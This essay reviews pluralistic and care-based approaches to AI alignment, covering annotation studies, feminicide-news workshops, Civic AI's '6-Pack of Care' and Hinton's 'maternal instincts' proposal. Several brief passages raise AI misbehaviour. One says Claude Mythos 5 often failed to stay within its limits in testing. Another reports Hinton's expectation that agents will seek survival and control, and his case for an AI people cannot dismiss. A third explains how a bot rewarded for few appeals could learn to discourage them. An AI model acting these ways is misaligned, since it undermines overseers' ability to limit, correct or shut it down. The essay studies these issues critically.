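The datasets DICES, PRISM, POPQUORN and Community Alignment already record facts such as age, gender and nationality alongside each person's judgements. This takes little extra work and makes it possible to check whether, for example, older annotators rate an answer as more harmful. But these facts stay the same whatever the annotator is judging. Suppose that 14 of the 20 dissenters in the earlier example are women, but what all 20 have in common is that they have nursed a sick parent. The demographic data would show how many are women, but only the dissenters' explanations would reveal the experience they share.

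Tags people choose for themselves are unreliable in other ways. The woman who noticed the language requirement also complained that luxury products exclude people on low incomes, and she tagged that complaint "Gender". Her written explanation was more informative than either her tag or her demographic record. Researchers could sensibly use the fixed demographic categories to find gaps between groups, and written explanations to work out what caused them.

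There is also a case for not tying judgements to identity at all. The objection to requiring native English is a good one regardless of who makes it, and a developer who labels it "Black woman" encourages others to treat it as a group's preference. One man in the study said that he had never experienced discrimination in hiring but could easily imagine how it would feel, so people can reach a relevant judgement without the matching identity. Arzberger and colleagues themselves warn that combining details about a worker can identify the worker even without a name.

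John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice impartially, as if they did not know their own class, race or sex. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that a language model might come closer to doing this than any human can, because it has learned from accounts of many identities and has none of its own. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere".

This is only an indirect argument against situated annotation, and Neuman concedes much of the feminist case. He grants that people told to forget race may also have to forget what racism did to them, and that affluent, well-connected people produce a disproportionate share of the text that models learn from. The draft proposes experiments but reports no results from them.

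One of Neuman's proposed experiments would still be useful here. Neuman would describe invented peoples, such as the Orins and the Belans, by their income, health and exposure to risk, and then check whether a model's decisions change when familiar group names replace the invented ones. Developers could run a similar check on a reward model trained on situated annotations, to see whether it has learned that a native-English requirement can be unfair or merely that Black women tend to object to job advertisements. Identity is a good guide for choosing annotators, but it doesn't establish that their answers are right.

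### The feminicide news workshops

Reflexive annotating lets dissenters explain themselves, but it does not let them change the question, as participants in the second project could. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) worked with 79 people from 35 countries, many of them activists and journalists, on a dataset about news coverage of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The team included Catherine D'Ignazio, co-author of *Data Feminism*, and was guided by three of that book's seven principles. It aimed to develop a taxonomy of harmful and constructive reporting, which might later support an AI tool for journalists or for activists who monitor the press.

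The first workshop, in December 2024, brought together 50 people, working in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The researchers had drafted the taxonomy in English and translated it. Their example of "sensational language" was "passionate outburst", which became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. The Spanish example therefore fit better under the taxonomy's separate category for excuses. Participants also disagreed about whether reports should give the exact location of a killing. Published guidelines conflict over whether to name victims, with some news organisations doing so to honour them and Korean media usually withholding names to protect families.

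The researchers held separate workshops, with 31 people in Spanish and 14 in English, instead of settling such differences by majority vote. They call this "bounding" context, which means restricting a group to people who share the experience that matters for the data, in this case mainly where they lived. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America and could work in groups for one country or region. One group discussed a Cuban report that a man had inflicted "several machete blows" on his ex-wife. A participant had labelled the phrase sensationalism. Another pointed out that naming such a weapon marks a poor community as violent, and the first then recalled that coverage of upper-class killers in Chile had been dignified. They concluded that the definition of "othering" should cover cases like this.

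The English speakers came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke English as a second language. They could compare their countries but found it much harder to agree on categories. A participant from Egypt said that English-language reports on feminicide there are usually more progressive than Arabic ones, so a dataset in English would make the country's press look more progressive than it is.

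Afterwards 28 people annotated articles on their own, averaging 15.5 each, or about 434 annotations in all. They kept in touch through group chats and weekly calls. Gao and colleagues paid each of them $40, plus $50 to $150 for larger contributions. The organisers did not want to reward sheer output, but the extra payments did. Although the project was designed to share power, the organisers kept control of the money. They promised payment without naming the amount, and decided not to consult the annotators about it, partly to avoid burdening them with a question over which they had little influence.

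### Whether tactical consensus is aggregation

Gao and colleagues call the Spanish speakers' agreement a "tactical consensus", meaning it was negotiated and is good enough to build a particular technology for a particular context. This is a kind of aggregation, because it combines 31 people's judgements into one taxonomy. The researchers did some of the combining themselves by coding the transcripts and revising the categories after each round.

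It still differs from a majority vote in two ways. A vote records people's existing judgements, whereas the participants in the machete discussion changed theirs after hearing reasons. Participants could also add categories. In the English workshop's European group, some people thought that an article gave too much detail about a murder, while one said that such details had helped her piece together a pattern of coercive control. The group decided that the taxonomy needed a separate label for excessive detail, which a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their votes on the old labels could not have produced.

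Discussion can also hide dissent. A confident speaker may persuade people or wear them down, and the finished taxonomy won't record who gave way. The participants also shared feminist commitments, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge made agreement easier. None of them was likely to defend the phrase "crimen pasional". A panel deciding how a chatbot should discuss abortion would have no such shared commitments, and it might reach no consensus or one that a minority resents.

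*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) offers a reasonable standard for such cases. Fixing contested meanings in a category is acceptable if its scope is limited, its rationale is recorded, known dissent is preserved, and the people affected can revise it or appeal. The workshops did well on scope and revision while they lasted. They did less well on dissent, though two participants later offered to study the disagreements in the dataset. Gao and colleagues themselves question whether AI needs consensus, and suggest keeping annotators' reasons and confidence levels.

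One of Mushkani's earlier projects used such data to train an image generator. Over two years, participants from 30 community organisations proposed 634 concepts for good public spaces and narrowed them to six criteria, including safety and inclusivity. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons of images. To train the generator with direct preference optimisation, the researchers reduced the judgements to single preferences by majority vote. People favoured the new model's images over the original's more often than not, but many comparisons were neutral, which may hide disagreement. A participatory project can therefore improve a model and still return to majority voting at the last step.

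### What happened when activists helped build a model

Neither Arzberger and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues trained or tested a model on their new labels, though Gao and colleagues are experimenting with theirs. Both studies used small samples of self-selected participants and qualitative analysis. They are good evidence that people say different and often more useful things when asked differently, but they don't show whether models improve as a result. To test that, a developer could train one reward model on plain ratings and another on ratings with explanations, then have the people affected judge the results without knowing which model they came from.

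The closest evidence comes from the feminicide classifier that D'Ignazio and others designed with activists. Activists in many countries compile their own records of feminicide from the news because official data is often missing or poor. Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues describe the full system in *News as Data for Activists*. It searches news sites, scores each article for relevance, groups reports of the same killing and emails the results. Activists still read the articles, decide what counts as feminicide and write the record, often correcting for reports that blame the victim. For one American group, the system matched about 15,000 articles a day and passed on fewer than 1% of them.

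Dogan (2022), in *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*, reports that the first classifier correctly classified 81% of 74 test articles and caught 93% of the relevant ones. In an eight-week pilot, groups tracking all feminicides found cases they would otherwise have missed. Groups tracking the killings of Black or Indigenous women sometimes got no useful articles or wasted time on irrelevant ones. These groups gave average scores between 2.55 and 2.83 out of 5 when asked whether the tools had made the week's work easier, compared with 3.86 for the other groups. Dogan concludes that participation cannot fully prevent such failures.

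The team then built separate models with the groups that the first one had served badly. To find police killings of women, for example, one model selected articles about police violence and a second identified feminicides among them. In early evaluations, Bhargava and colleagues found that a much larger share of the articles these models returned was relevant. This supports bounding context with a trained model, though the task was finding news reports, whose relevance activists can check.

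## Proposals to build AI around care

Once developers have collected people's judgements, they still have to decide what an AI system should do with them. One group of answers starts from care, and the most developed of these builds on the work of the political theorist Joan Tronto. Her *Moral Boundaries* (1993) divides care into four phases and attaches a virtue to each. Suppose an old man who lives alone has stopped eating properly. A neighbour notices, which is "caring about" and takes attentiveness. Somebody accepts the job of helping him, which is "taking care of" and takes responsibility. A cook brings meals he can chew, which is "care-giving" and takes competence. The cook then finds out whether he ate them, which is "care-receiving" and takes responsiveness. *Caring Democracy* (2013) added a fifth phase, "caring with", whose virtue is solidarity. Here citizens share the work of care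 fairly, so that the man's meals don't depend on his having a kind neighbour.

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI have turned Tronto's five phases of care into design principles for AI. In their project, Civic AI, they add a sixth principle and call the set the "6-Pack of Care".

| Part | Tronto's phase | What the project asks for |
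|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Caring about | Find out what people close to a problem can see and institutions have missed |
| Responsibility | Taking care of | Name who is accountable, what powers they have and what happens if they fail |
| Competence | Care-giving | Show that the system works in practice, and that its failures do little damage |
| Responsiveness | Care-receiving | Let affected people contest results and force repairs |
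| Solidarity | Caring with | Reward cooperation, and let people leave and take their data with them |
| Symbiosis | (none) | Keep the system local, limited and ready to shut down |

Tang and Green call a system of this kind a *kami*, after the Shinto spirit of a particular place. A school might have one and a clinic another. Tang and Green rely on the community to keep correcting the system, rather than trying to settle the right values in advance. They call this "alignment-by-process".

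### A complaint to a flood-relief bot

Civic AI's running example is an invented city that launches a chatbot after a flood to help people claim emergency cash. The city first publishes a contract that requires the bot to decide urgent claims within 48 hours and lets an oversight board pause it if denials in any district exceed 25%. Elena lives in a district of night-shift workers and has no paper lease, so the bot rejects her claim. Denials there reach 31% in a day. The board pauses the bot and restores an older rule on proof of residence, and the city compensates wrongly refused claimants from money it had set aside.

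Next in Civic AI's story, speakers of one language complain that the bot has mistranslated the rules on proof. The project pays local groups to write a test of translation quality. The bot fails the test and pauses again. Bilingual reviewers correct the rules, and engineers retrain the bot to pay on time without provoking a surge of appeals from any group. Elena gets a text message with a new decision and an explanation of what changed. After six weeks, the city's housing office takes over the records and the bot shuts down.

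Here a complaint changes the rule itself, a step ordinary RLHF lacks. But the 25% trigger is also an aggregate, so it can hide harm to a minority, as a reward model can. Suppose a district files 1,000 claims, 50 of them from speakers of one language. If the bot rejects all 50 and a tenth of the other 950, the denial rate is 14.5%, too low to trigger a pause. The speakers in the story got help because they complained, but people who expect nothing from officials often don't complain. Rewarding the bot for a low number of appeals could also teach it to discourage them. Civic AI anticipates a maze of appeal steps and prescribes a single button, but a discouraging message beside the button might deter people just as well.

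The story is fiction, but the project also cites a real case. In a speech at Oxford, Tang (2026) described how Taiwan responded in 2024 to scam advertisements that used deepfakes of public figures. Organisers texted 200,000 people at random and chose 447 by lottery to mirror the population. They deliberated in 44 online rooms while AI transcribed and summarised the discussion, and 85% endorsed the main recommendations. Within a year, advertisements impersonating people had fallen by 94%.

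Tang attributes the fall to giving people a voice. But the participants discussed how platforms should verify advertisers and who should be liable for losses, and strict rules on those points might have worked no matter who proposed them. The case is also about AI helping people govern advertising, so it isn't evidence of whether a community can keep an AI system aligned.

### Loyal agents in conflict

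When Tang presented the framework on an alignment forum, one reader objected that it assumed AI systems were already mostly aligned and that its list of risks left out rogue AI. Tang replied that there are two alignment problems, a "vertical" one of making a single agent loyal and a "horizontal" one of keeping a society of loyal agents out of conflict, and that the 6-Pack is meant for the second.

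An agent that is loyal to one community can harm another. If two towns on a river each had an agent running their floodgates, the upstream agent could save its own town by releasing water onto the other. Making the agents more loyal would not help, because each is already perfectly loyal to its own town. The towns need a shared rule and somewhere to take complaints.

Still, the reply concedes most of the objection. Tang's defence against power-seeking is to limit an agent's scope and lifetime by design instead of policing its motives. Civic AI acknowledges that such limits need deliberate engineering. They also need an agent that stays within them, which Claude Mythos 5 often failed to do in its test environment, so a flood bot that won't shut down after six weeks is a vertical problem. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* is suitably modest, calling existing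 technical methods "indispensable" and its own approach a complement to them.

### Care and contract

Contract theories justify rules as ones that free and equal people would agree to. Care ethicists object that everyone starts life unable to agree to anything, and that many people end it that way. In *Love's Labor* (1999), the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argued that contract theories fail both dependent people and those who look after them. A carer can't bargain as hard as other workers, because someone may go hungry if the carer walks out.

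A standard model of bargaining, developed by the mathematician John Nash, illustrates the problem. In its simplest form, two parties dividing 100 units each get what they would have had without a deal, plus half of what remains. If a care company could earn 40 units elsewhere and a patient's family would get nothing without a deal, the company gets 70 and the family gets 30, because the family needs the deal more.

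This matters for the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that stakeholders should negotiate standards for each AI system's role. Suppose a manufacturer, a nursing home, an insurer and some relatives negotiate the standards for a care robot. They might all accept a robot that prevents falls by keeping a woman with dementia in her chair, even though she likes to walk to the window. The home would face fewer lawsuits, the insurer would pay out less and the relatives would worry less.

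Contract theorists can reply that Rawls's impartial choice of principles would remove the company's advantage, although Rawls assumed that everyone could cooperate over a complete life and postponed the question of severe disability. They can also cite T. M. Scanlon, who allows trustees to speak for those who can't speak for themselves. A trustee could object to the chair, but would first have to learn about the window, probably from the aide who has noticed that the woman gets restless at four o'clock every afternoon.

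Care ethics is therefore a better guide to what she needs, while a negotiated standard can give her trustee the power to insist on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could accept this and still keep negotiation, but they would need to add trustees for people who can't bargain and pay aides for the time they spend negotiating.

### Can a reward represent a relationship?

Companion chatbots can do harm through a long series of replies that each look fine. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, conclude that preference optimisation "cannot represent relational ethics at all". Their first main reason is that preferences are what a user would choose if asked, so they leave out obligations that arise from a system's design without anyone choosing them. Their second is that RLHF misses attachment that grows over months, because it rates single outputs.

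One of Pasandi and Pasandi's cases is Replika, a companion app that about half its users treated as a romantic partner. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, its maker Luka removed the romantic features without notice, and many users grieved. They cite a Harvard Business School paper which found that the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Annotators comparing one reply with another could not have foreseen these effects.

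The complaint about single outputs applies to today's preference data, but not to optimisation in general. Reinforcement learning was designed to maximise reward over a sequence of actions. In the 2017 experiment that launched modern RLHF, which Christian (2025) describes in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, people compared video clips of a simulated robot attempting a backflip. Each clip showed a stretch of behaviour, and people could in principle compare six months of conversation in the same way.

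Suppose annotators give a comforting reply 3 points and a reply that suggests ringing a friend 2 points. With one conversation a day for 180 days, always comforting the user earns 540 points and always suggesting the friend earns 360. But if relying on the app harms the user by the equivalent of 300 points over that period, comfort is worth only 240. The same algorithm, trained on a 180-day score that includes this harm, would learn to suggest the friend. Civic AI's retrained flood bot already has a reward of roughly this kind, based on appeals from each group. The project also proposes rewarding "trust-under-loss", the trust people keep after a decision goes against them.

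If a moral view can consistently rank every possible history of a relationship, and the number of histories is finite, then numbers can represent that ranking. A care ethicist may deny that such a ranking exists, arguing that neglecting a parent and betraying a friend can't be measured on a common scale. Developers could still rule out the worst histories and leave the rest unranked.

The practical difficulties are worse. One rating after six months gives developers little information about which of 180 replies caused harm. Users who depend on an app may rate it highly for that reason. Developers could instead measure whether users still see their friends, but a measure can be gamed. Christian gives the example of the economist Joshua Gans, who paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and found her force-feeding him water.

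The argument about obligations holds up better. Training can take some obligations into account, because annotators could judge whether a conversation breaches a duty rather than which conversation they prefer. But the duty to warn users before changing their companion falls on Luka, and training the chatbot can't fulfill it. Pasandi and Pasandi propose "relational impact assessments" that would require companies to give notice and support before such changes. They call this complementary to alignment, a more defensible position than "at all".

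### Christian on learning to care

Christian, who writes about computer science, sees each training method as a different relationship. A person who writes a reward by hand is like a manager setting incentives for a subordinate. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system is like an apprentice who watches someone, infers what they are trying to do and adopts the goal. RLHF gives people whatever a focus group would approve of. Christian thinks the field as a whole has been moving towards something like care. RLHF doesn't quite fit this trend, however, because it replaces the goals of the person being helped with the tastes of the focus group.

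Adopting someone's goals isn't enough for care. A system that infers what a compulsive gambler wants and helps them get it enables the compulsion. According to Christian, good carers accept people as they are, help them look after themselves and one another, and sometimes refuse them. Christian considers four grounds for refusal: the carer's own goals, what the person will later be glad of, the person's higher purposes, and an objective standard of well-being.

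A system that influences someone for years can also influence what they end up grateful for. This weakens later gratitude as a ground, though it is the most tempting of the four because it seems to let the person judge. Christian doesn't choose among the four grounds, but any developer of a caring machine would have to.

### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, thinks companies should give AI "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported Hinton's remarks at a conference in Las Vegas that August. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and gain control, and doubts that people can dominate it. The only model he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He argues that most AIs with maternal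 instincts would not want to get rid of them, because they would not want people to die.

Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objects that Hinton's metaphor treats care as feminine and women's self-sacrifice as natural, and that it leaves power with a few companies and the privileged people who run them. Boran cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who points out that human maternal feeling depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li also disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

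The part of Hinton's idea that doesn't depend on the comparison to mothers survives these criticisms. It holds that a very capable system is safer if it aims for people to do well and aims to keep that goal. Thagard's point about hormones doesn't refute this, since a machine might protect people reliably without them. But nobody has a dependable way to give a system such a goal or to check that it has one.

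Tronto's account of care differs from Hinton's on more than gender. *Moral Boundaries* warned against treating care as women's morality, partly because doing so keeps care out of politics. Tronto sees care as work that a society assigns and can reassign. Civic AI lists several "passes" that Tronto says people use to avoid this work, including a "production pass" for those who claim that earning money excuses them. A company that built an AI mother and then went back to pursuing revenue would be using that pass.

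Hinton and Civic AI also give contradictory advice. Hinton recommends an AI that people can't dismiss (Boran quotes him as saying that "you can't fire your mother"), whereas the 6-Pack requires that people can always shut the system down. A guardian that can't be dismissed is a needless danger if people will keep the ability to shut AI systems down. But if they will lose that ability, the system's motives matter more than any contract, and Hinton is at least working on the right problem.

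### Objections to care ethics

Carers can be paternalistic, and Tang recalls Tronto's warning that colonialism was also presented as care. Tronto's safeguard is responsiveness, which requires carers to look at how the person responded to the care before they call it a success. But according to Civic AI, Tronto also accepts that "the person cared for need not be the one who responds". Someone else has to respond for a newborn, but doing so for an adult who can speak would allow the same paternalism. A developer should therefore let other people judge the care only when the person receiving it can't.

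Care also tends to favour whoever is nearby. Nel Noddings wrote in 1984 that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because the caring could not be completed in them unless she abandoned people she was already obliged to care for. She later softened this view. Tronto rejects favouring those nearby as an excuse, and counts "taking care of my own" among the passes. Local AI systems face the same objection, since a rich town can afford a more attentive *kami* than a poor one. Solidarity is supposed to correct this, but shared standards and portable data won't cover the cost of the poor town's system.

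A third worry is that care makes people dependent. Kittay answers that dependence is a normal part of every life, and that the injustice lies in how societies treat dependent people and their carers. It also matters who profits from the dependence. A physiotherapist succeeds when the patient no longer needs treatment, whereas Replika charged $19.99 a month for its relationship features and lost that income when a user stopped needing them. The flood bot's six-week limit suits an emergency but would be cruel to someone with dementia, who will need more help each year.

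Care ethics is weakest when the people being cared for have competing needs. If a nurse has one free hour and two patients need it, care ethics gives no rule for choosing between them. Care ethicists reply that a good nurse decides from particulars, such as who is in pain and who went without yesterday, and that a formula would miss some of these. This defence is reasonable for a nurse but works less well for a system that decides thousands of claims a day, because people in the same situation should get the same answer and anyone refused should get a reason. Many care ethicists, including Virginia Held, accept that care needs justice as well.

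According to Daniela Hombach's review in Soziopolis, *Gerechtigkeit und Sorge als leitende KI-Prinzipien*, the sociologist Tanja Kubes asks in *Code und Care* (2026) what AI would be like if justice and care guided it instead of efficiency and profit. Kubes calls bias, discrimination and concentrated power the "easy problems" because existing institutions could in principle tackle them. The "hard problems" are modern Western assumptions that separate humans from nature and rational knowledge from bodily experience. Hombach argues that this division is too neat because discrimination also involves those assumptions.

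An example in Kubes's *Warum Feministische KI Smart Glasses so niemals bauen würde* (2026) shows why a designer might want both justice and care. A woman is dozing by a swimming pool while a stranger films her through camera glasses. The only safeguard is a small light, which the owner can pay a little to have drilled out. The glasses aren't defective, and their buyers may be delighted with them. The woman isn't a customer, so no survey of users' preferences would include her. Justice gives her a claim even against a stranger who has no relationship with her, and a designer who cared about bystanders would have thought of her before the glasses went on sale.

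The pairing doesn't settle every case. If the wearer is blind and uses the camera to get around, both people have needs and claims. Glasses that describe the scene aloud and store no images might satisfy both people, but a designer would have to ask them to find out.
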